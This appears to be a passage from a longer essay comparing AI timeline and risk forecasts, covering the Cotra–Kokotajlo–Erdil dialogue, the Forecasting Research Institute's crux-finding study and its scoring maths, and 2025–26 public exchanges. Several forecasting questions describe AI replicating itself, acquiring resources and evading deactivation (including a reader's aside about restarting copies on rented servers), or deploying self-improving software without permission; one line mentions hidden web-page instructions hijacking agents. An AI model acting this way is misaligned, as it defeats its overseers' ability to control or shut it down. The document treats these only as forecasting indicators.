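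### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

Erdil had also described his median world. Companies would keep scaling for five to ten years, until the largest training runs used between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations and supplies of chips ran short. AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and a single AI lab might earn about $30 billion a year within ten. AI would be a valuable industry, much like the technology industry of 2023, but it wouldn't transform the economy. Cotra gave a 15% chance to this world or a slower one.

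The gold came in July 2025, less than two years later. OpenAI's revenue was $4 billion in 2024, and a reviewer of the dialogue noted in early 2025 that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, which would bring OpenAI to about $30 billion in 2026. That projection was close, and by the end of November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune in December. It had reached Erdil's ten-year figure in about three years.

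Erdil was therefore wrong by a factor of about three on both, but he changed his date by much less. In early 2025 he said that full automation of remote jobs was 30 years away instead of 40. He thought AGI still needed the ability to stay coherent over long tasks and to plan and act independently, and he explained that these abilities had improved only about as fast as he expected. A gold medal and a large income could come early without these abilities also coming early.

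Cotra looked back at the same time and found AI had progressed faster than she expected in one way and slower in another. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master them in two to three years, and they were on course to do it in about half that time. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and none had appeared. If the assistant had appeared too, she said, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

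Kokotajlo thought the missing assistant mattered much less, because he had never expected one in 2024. *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote in 2021, forecasts one year at a time, with each year building on the last, and useful AI assistants arrive only in 2026. Cotra said the two of them differed over whether a helpful product must come before superintelligence. She said many people strongly believe it must, Kokotajlo hardly believes it, and she was in between.

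Agents continued to improve faster than Cotra predicted. According to *AI #157*, a newsletter from early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours, meaning roughly that it could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Cotra had recently predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but one that doubled every three or four months would reach 24 hours well before then. *AI #157* warns that METR's estimate was very noisy.

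Kokotajlo's scenario was too fast, though he had never offered it as his median, which was about a year later. In 2026, he thought the world was roughly at stage 4, then conceded that stage 3 was arguable. Models didn't yet learn continually from their users, and people who weren't programmers mostly still used them as chatbots. He accepted a suggestion that the scenario fits well if every delay is 1.7 times as long. This puts agents in spring 2025, dependable first attempts at new tasks in late 2025, stage 4 at the end of 2026, stage 5 in autumn 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2028.

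Stage 4 of the scenario has AI writing "quite a lot of code". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into its products and systems, and closer to 90% when throwaway scripts were included. The scenario's claim about doubled productivity also looks right by November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. But no lab had shown that AI was doing basically all of its research, so the step that would have changed Erdil's view most had not happened.

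One reader pointed out that if stage 4 had arrived, the three forecasters should now give 90%, 75% and 30% to AGI within about two and a half years, and suspected that all three gave lower probabilities. Erdil's was lower, and he could no longer remember how he had interpreted stage 4. He concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive. During the dialogue he had warned that the stages were too vague to judge, and he now said that this prediction had come true, unlike many of his predictions about the pace of progress.

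Erdil's numbers roughly support this. He put actual progress at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, meaning he had given progress at least this fast a 20% to 25% chance. To justify 30%, he would have needed to see something he had thought at most 20% likely, and this falls just short. If Kokotajlo had given progress at least this fast an even chance, the first two or three years would favour Kokotajlo's view by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 2.5, or 1 to 1.3 bits. A reader who had given that view a 25% chance in 2023 would have moved to 40% to 45%.

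### An unfamiliar kind of video game

Erdil did accept one test that could change his mind. Suppose developers train an AI to pick up new video games, using only platform games, puzzle adventures and visual novels. They then give it a first-person shooter, and it becomes decent after about an hour of play. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards Cotra's view.

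Cotra said that extreme transfer of this kind would in turn move her towards Kokotajlo's timelines. Kokotajlo didn't regard it as a crux, because he expected AI research to speed up without it. Cotra wasn't sure it would happen within the decade and leaned slightly towards no. All three could therefore keep their forecasts if the transfer didn't happen, so the test could provide evidence for shorter timelines but hardly any against them.

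Stage 3 of the scenario had also included games, but it raised Erdil's estimate only from 12% to 15%. He had assumed that these games would mostly resemble ones the model had already seen. He cared about how much the test differed from the training, which an observer can't judge from a recording of an AI playing well.

The closest public equivalent is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small original games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, as Mowshowitz reported, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

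These scores meet a good part of Erdil's condition. The models worked out games that nobody had explained to them, and in 2023 he had doubted that systems built like GPT-4 would learn this way any time soon. But the games are simple and turn-based, while a first-person shooter requires a player to react in real time in three dimensions. Developers also had eight months to prepare for the format. If they trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles, the test was much closer to the training than Erdil had in mind. GPT-6.2 Astra gained an extra 30 points from an adapted setup, which suggests that preparation by people still made a difference.

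A fairer version of his test would use a commercial game from a genre that the developers could show they had left out of training. This may now be impossible, because large models are trained on so much text and video about games that nearly any training set will cover first-person shooters.

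## Structured searches for cruxes by the Forecasting Research Institute

A few months before Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared their forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more formal search for cruxes. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them eight weeks to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. They disagreed mainly about risk, and timelines were one part of the dispute. By the end, the median member of the "concerned" group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

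In this format, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and try to settle in advance what evidence should move each of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the collaboration as a follow-up to a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months in that tournament without either side materially changing the other's views.

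### A dispute about risk, and partly about dates

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%, so the large gap between the two groups was deliberate.

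The two groups agreed that something like AGI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability of such growth than every concerned participant.

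Most of these sceptics didn't doubt that AGI would arrive, but they expected a long delay between AI that does most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. They thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run out of useful training data. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

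Some of the 405-year difference may come from the question's wording, since two participants who imagined the same future could have given very different dates. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether AI would count as the main force if people deferred to AI advisers that truly served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs.

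### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

The sceptics began by reading the main arguments for worrying about AI. Everybody then debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with somebody from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas.

Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 "flash" questions and about an hour on each of four others. One of the four, on 15% growth, had a resolution date of 2070 instead of 2030.

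For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and their probability of a catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because they could calculate it. A participant's current probability of a catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities with and without the event, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For example, if someone puts a catastrophe at 20%, the event at 35%, and a catastrophe given the event at 28%, their probability of a catastrophe without the event must be about 15.7%. The organisers dropped thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

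### How much a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to measure how much a question's answer would change one person's mind, and how much closer it would bring two people's views. Both measures use the earlier formula for the expected evidence from a bet. D(*a*, *b*) is that expected evidence, in bits, when the event has probability *a* under the correct view and *b* under the other.

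Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the event in the question. The value of information to one person is the average size of the change in that person's estimate:

value of information = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

For the person who starts at 20% and might move to 28% or 15.7%, this comes to 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum. That was a good score by the standards of the study. (Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which give smaller values but the same percentages.)

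For two people with estimates *a* and *b*, the gap is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). The value of discrimination is the amount by which they should expect the gap to shrink:

value of discrimination = gap now − [*q* × gap if *C* + (1 − *q*) × gap if not *C*]

Here *q* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, and its odds are the square root of the product of their odds. A positive result means that learning the answer should bring their views closer together, and a negative one means that it should move them further apart.

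The highest-scoring question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that the best AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake gave this a 15% chance, and a concerned participant they call Yael gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
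|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33, or about 1.55 bits. That is 5.35% smaller than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they seem to have taken 5.35% off the first number. Averaging the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points, so the question would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

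Even that point depends on whose probability we use. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by the 31.5% probability Yael gives the event, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake should expect it to fall to 20.9, because Blake thinks it more likely than Yael does that evaluators will find nothing, which would lower Yael's forecast to 19.4%. If both had given the event the same probability, neither could have expected the gap in percentage points to shrink.

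A good crux therefore closely resembles a separating observation, since the two sides have to give it different probabilities. Another sceptic, Flint, gave these abilities a 1% chance, and a concerned participant, Riley, gave them 55%. For that pair, the same question would close 23% of the gap.

### Which questions scored well

The question about self-replicating AI was the best for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, counting its flash and hour-long versions together. The runner-up, which was best for only seven pairings, was whether an AI would, unprompted, write software that was better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission.

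The table shows each group's median probability for selected events, and the share of the gap that learning the answer would close for the median pair. A minus sign means the gap would widen. The deadline is 2030 unless the table gives another.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
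| A robot follows written instructions to assemble a complicated model car | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% |
| The compute needed for a record benchmark score falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
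| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | −1.0% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

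Many of the events that people usually argue about scored badly. A rise in US growth to 4% wouldn't have changed the median participant's risk estimate in either group, partly because it didn't seem unusual enough to indicate much about AI. Growth above 15% would be very unusual, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

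Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. These questions are hardly cruxes in the usual sense, because participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign that persuasive but unknown evidence had appeared.

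The self-replication question would narrow the gap mostly through a negative answer, because several more years of progress without these abilities would make the concerned group a little less worried. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the groups would still be more than 20 points apart.

Low starting estimates also limited how much any question could be expected to change a forecast. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The questions' deadline left another 70 years in which a catastrophe might happen, and nobody forecast how their estimate would change if several surprises occurred together. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better questions may exist.

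An outsider might learn more from some of these events than the participants would. Given the two groups' median forecasts for self-replication, a positive finding would provide 4.6 bits of evidence for the concerned group's near-term forecasts, and the absence of one would provide 0.4 bits for the sceptics'. The expected evidence is 0.86 bits if the concerned group is right, far more than the Olympiad bet offered. But this would only show which group had better predicted AI up to 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should lead anyone to trust the group's forecasts about 2100.

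### How reliable the answers were

Each group had eleven people, so chance could easily have produced much of the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from their participants. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top, but many of the others changed places, and most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

Participants also gave different answers when they had more time. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, with the second much larger than the first. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's work on a nearly identical question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned group's probability for self-replication also fell, from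 40% in the short version to 25% in the longer one.

A LessWrong reader also disputed the wording of the self-replication question, asking whether an AI could "evade deactivation" by renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that was switched off, or would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would be much harder than the other two abilities. One sceptic made a similar point during the study, saying that a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form. If a concerned participant pictured the break-in and a sceptic pictured the rented servers, they could appear to disagree about what the evidence meant when they were imagining different evidence.

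### The mathematics question

At least one of the questions seems to have been settled early. It asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The rules require only that a panel from the funder, Open Philanthropy, judge that somebody found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. Alpöge guided the search that led to the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis, but Claude's contribution almost certainly meets that standard.

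The sceptics, who were less worried about AI, had given this a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's 10%. The proof is therefore one bit of evidence for the sceptics' forecasts, although these were medians of ten-minute guesses.

The groups had agreed beforehand that one of the most famous achievements in mathematics would give them very little information about whether AI would destroy humanity, so it should have had almost no effect on their main disagreement. The question about it was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic.

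Most of the other questions can be settled early only if the event happens, so a full comparison of the two groups has to wait until 2030.

### How far views moved

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had grown.

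This casts some doubt on the method, because concerned participants had often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. If people can't predict how they will react to news two months away, their predictions about 2030 deserve some caution.

One sceptic, asked to imagine the next seven years, saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that this probably made their current forecast too low, and raised it from one in 100 million to one in 10 million. They later raised it to one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

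Such small movements aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Four explanations for the remaining gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to the groups misunderstanding each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

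A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out the first argument on that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each group was multiplying a long series of probabilities and getting a small number, the concerned group for survival and the sceptics for extinction. They disagreed about which outcome would happen by default, and no single event before 2030 was likely to settle that.

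The scores show that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap. Longer-term expectations explained more. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or extremely low well-being. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They were 35% and 7.6% respectively for the period before 2100, and 1% and 20% for 2200 to 3023. On this broader definition, much of the dispute is about when such an outcome would happen. The groups also look far closer, even for this century, than they do in their estimates of existential catastrophe.

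The last explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought more about what had happened to other species when humans arrived, and doubted that historical averages were much use for something as new as AI.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about what this showed. One wondered whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or only when they supported its fears about AI, which would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. The first reader accepted this but said it didn't help the concerned group, because an argument that doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good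 enough.

That objection would be strong if the question were about next year. But superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anybody can forecast technological change well over many decades. The superforecasters' doubts deserve some weight, but we can't judge how much from their record.

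### Interviews as a source of better questions

For its conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters individually to get forecasting questions. Each gave a probability that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change this estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. Linking these events gives a simple tree of conditional probabilities.

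The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would react to either outcome. For comparison, the researchers took the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, nine scored as more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

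| Question | Source | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms or property from many people in a country | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" research | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a long-running public bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
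| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |

Answers to the platform questions closest to a forecast of AGI would have barely changed these superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The questions can still be good ones, because people often forecast an event out of interest in the event itself, and the platforms weren't trying to find indicators of something else. The study also measured how much an answer would change individual forecasters' views, not whether it would bring two camps closer together, so even a high-scoring question might not narrow a disagreement.

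The eight superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether AI had been aligned. The method took a lot of work, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

On average, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there was a "warning shot", a harmful event that reveals the danger of AI before a larger disaster. This surprised one reader of the results, who agreed that a warning shot would suggest that AI was dangerous but pointed out that it might also frighten governments and companies into acting. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of a warning shot, see the same one happen, and change their estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions.

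## Published exchanges of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute had to recruit people who disagreed, but in 2025 several well-known forecasters looked for cruxes with their opponents on their own initiative. They argued more about capabilities and the economy than about extinction. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement. Ajeya Cotra asked Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, what would change his mind. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch, discussed why Erdil expected AI to transform the economy later than Barnett did. Together, the participants named about ten observations that would change someone's view, nearly all of which would shorten a long timeline rather than lengthen a short one.

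### Two opposed forecasts and a joint statement

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland agreed that he and his co-authors had mainly tried to get the overall course of events right, and that many of the specific events were unlikely.

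The second is an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on the Bankless podcast *LIMITLESS* in June 2025. The next month, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, which the magazine Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

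The statement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. The table compares the two sides' forecasts as of November 2025.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI beat human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028? | Possibly | Possibly |
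| Could AI still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029? | Yes, without much surprise | Yes, without much surprise |
| Will strong AGI arrive before 2029? | Probably not, "though only barely" | No |
| When will AI stop failing at such errands? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will do many jobs better for at least 50 years |
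| What happens once AI automates AI research? | An intelligence explosion | Real-world bottlenecks limit the gains |

They also agreed that, until strong AGI, automating one part of AI research would mostly shift the bottleneck to another part, so progress would speed up, but not dramatically. They disagreed about what happens once AI research no longer needs humans. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory, because the AI has to learn from the real world, which takes time.

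Some of this agreement is only apparent. Both sides said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it any time soon. Suppose Kokotajlo's side gave strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029 and the other side gave it 3%. If 2029 began without it, that would be 0.6 bits of evidence for the other side, enough to lower a reader's probability that Kokotajlo's side is right from 25% to 18%. The workshop participants were looking for events that one side expected and the other didn't, so they could easily have missed a difference of this kind.

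Kapoor and Narayanan have said their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and companies deploy it within the next decade, but that can't serve as an early test. In a footnote to Asterisk's joint statement, they also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one. Self-improvement could come earlier, but people would disagree about when it had begun.

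The flight-booking forecast has the opposite problem. The two sides disagree about whether AI will book flights as dependably as a travel agent by 2035, and a judge could easily test this, but all three medians for strong AGI fall in or before that year.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan that Asterisk published in April 2025, produced a longer list of tests. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. For example, developers of a travel-booking agent have to try it on real websites and real trips to learn how it fails, and few customers want to risk being stranded during those trials.

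Cotra asked what would happen if an AI could learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to obtain, and then needed only a little real experience. Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer of this kind would count heavily against his view. He would be most convinced if developers produced a real-world ability almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and drafting a good legal complaint. He would also find it fairly strong evidence if an AI learned a new language to human fluency from a phrasebook.

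Both saw that transfer is hard to judge, because companies don't publish what their AIs train on.

Cotra then suggested an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but only by checking everything three times, which would make it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect the cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no sign that developers could achieve this reliability with more computing power alone. This seems the best test in the conversation, lacking only a probability from each of them. A small team could run it, a judge could count the failures, and it could happen well before AGI.

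Her next suggestion was a general assistant, appearing in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. He said that would be a big shift. People had expected such agents almost immediately after GPT-4 but had since discovered half a dozen obstacles, including unreliability, cost and hidden instructions on web pages that hijack the agent.

The assistant's absence would be weaker evidence. Cotra feared that AI companies would put most of their effort into speeding up AI research and not bother with a good assistant until better AI made one easy to build. But she also said that year that her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if an assistant had already appeared. To be consistent, she should have lengthened her timelines at least slightly each year that none appeared.

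Finally, Cotra imagined that outsiders could see inside the AI companies and saw AIs become team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Cotra doubted that outsiders would get to see it, and both wanted rules requiring companies to disclose more.

Narayanan also said he would accept that some level of AI is too dangerous to build if cyberattackers gained an advantage over defenders as AI improved. He never asked Cotra what would lengthen her timeline.

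Narayanan preferred to have people collect many indicators and judge which worldview they fit best, rather than ask narrow yes-or-no questions. This could capture claims that nobody can word precisely, but it makes it easier to pick favourable evidence. In his conversation with Barnett, Erdil illustrated this danger using a coin tossed 1,000 times. Someone who wants to argue that the coin favours heads will have about 500 heads to choose from. Narayanan's approach could work if both sides chose the indicators in advance and said what they expected from each.

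### Erdil and Barnett on the missing abilities

In a conversation recorded in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's median for 30% growth was later, at 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause growth that fast.

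They largely agreed about the next five years, both expecting AI to become useful without transforming the economy. Erdil also expected one more ability to improve as dramatically as mathematical reasoning had, though he guessed it wouldn't be agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong.

Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered three large areas in about ten years: games, then language, then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or so were left, AI might master them in another 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that developers had increased the computing power behind AI by nine orders of magnitude over the same period, or about three for each area. He expected a little more than three further orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for one more area, and slower growth after that. He also suspected that more than three areas were left, because people keep noticing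 new ones as AI masters the old.

Agency worried him most. Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had been trained on many guides to the game and could have told a stuck player what to do. When something unexpected happened, models often treated the game as broken.

Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency that he trusted. He would be more impressed by models becoming competent at Pokémon-style games without a guide than by fast revenue growth. Barnett didn't dispute the test. He thought the main crux was how far skills would transfer. Erdil and Cotra had also disagreed about this in 2023, and Cotra and Narayanan now did too.

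Barnett and Erdil came close to a simpler test without noticing. Erdil described puzzles in which a model searches numbered files for a password and pays a dollar for each file it opens. Every other file is empty, and the model is told that if any file is empty, all those with lower numbers are too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. Barnett expected AI to solve this class of problem within a few years, and Erdil expected it to take longer. They could have bet on whether AI would solve a few dozen new puzzles of this kind by a set date. The bet would have been cheap to run, easy to judge and likely to be settled before AGI.

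### Erdil's forecast from revenue

A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) based his forecast on money. He gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within 10. He had previously told Barnett "maybe 30" years for jobs that people could in principle do remotely.

Erdil looked for a trend he could extend to full automation. He chose the revenue of NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips that run AI, over benchmark scores because nobody knows what score corresponds to replacing remote workers. He estimated that Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from jobs they could do at home. The US has about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, and he reduced this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done from home. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the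 same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow. NVIDIA had added about the same amount of annual revenue each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. Internet companies' revenue had doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but at most twice more since then after inflation. Erdil guessed that the growth rate of AI revenue would fall by about 30% with each doubling. At that rate, if one doubling takes a year, the fourth after it would take about four years.

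AI that sped up its own development could break this pattern. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of computing power no more than doubled. He thought that researchers' jobs were harder to automate than they looked, and that ten times as many researchers would soon run short of computing power for their experiments. He still expected explosive growth eventually, once AI had automated much of the economy and could build more chips, factories and power stations. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave a date of 2045 or later and claimed that the economy would then double every year.

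One weakness of his argument is that he treats AIs roughly as extra workers. AIs that were much smarter than any person and thought 50 times as fast might find ways around a shortage of experiments that no number of ordinary researchers would find.

In November 2026, Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In 2025, he had given 10% on a slightly different question, with a deadline more than six years later. His view of the possibility of a sudden acceleration had shifted much more than his new median of 2040 suggests.

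### Why slow adoption fits both views

Much of the argument in these exchanges is about diffusion, the spread of a new technology through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and learn when to trust it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both this prediction and the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

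Erdil and Barnett made a similar point about the light bulb. In 1870, a bulb was useless to nearly everyone because homes had no electricity. Edison grew rich largely by arranging the investment that made bulbs useful, which was harder than coming up with the idea.

Slow adoption is poor evidence about how capable AI is. Suppose AI could do 40% of office work but firms had handed over only a tenth of that 40%. The effect on the economy would be much the same as if AI could do 4% and firms had handed over all of it, so an economist who looked only at output couldn't tell the two cases apart.

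*AI 2027* doesn't depend on fast adoption either. In its scenario, the decisive change happens inside a few AI companies, which can use their own models the day training ends. Adoption in hospitals and law courts may take decades, but Cotra told Narayanan that she was worried about the first place where AI has explosive effects, not the last job it replaces. Narayanan replied that whatever happened inside AI companies, the rest of the world would feel it gradually.

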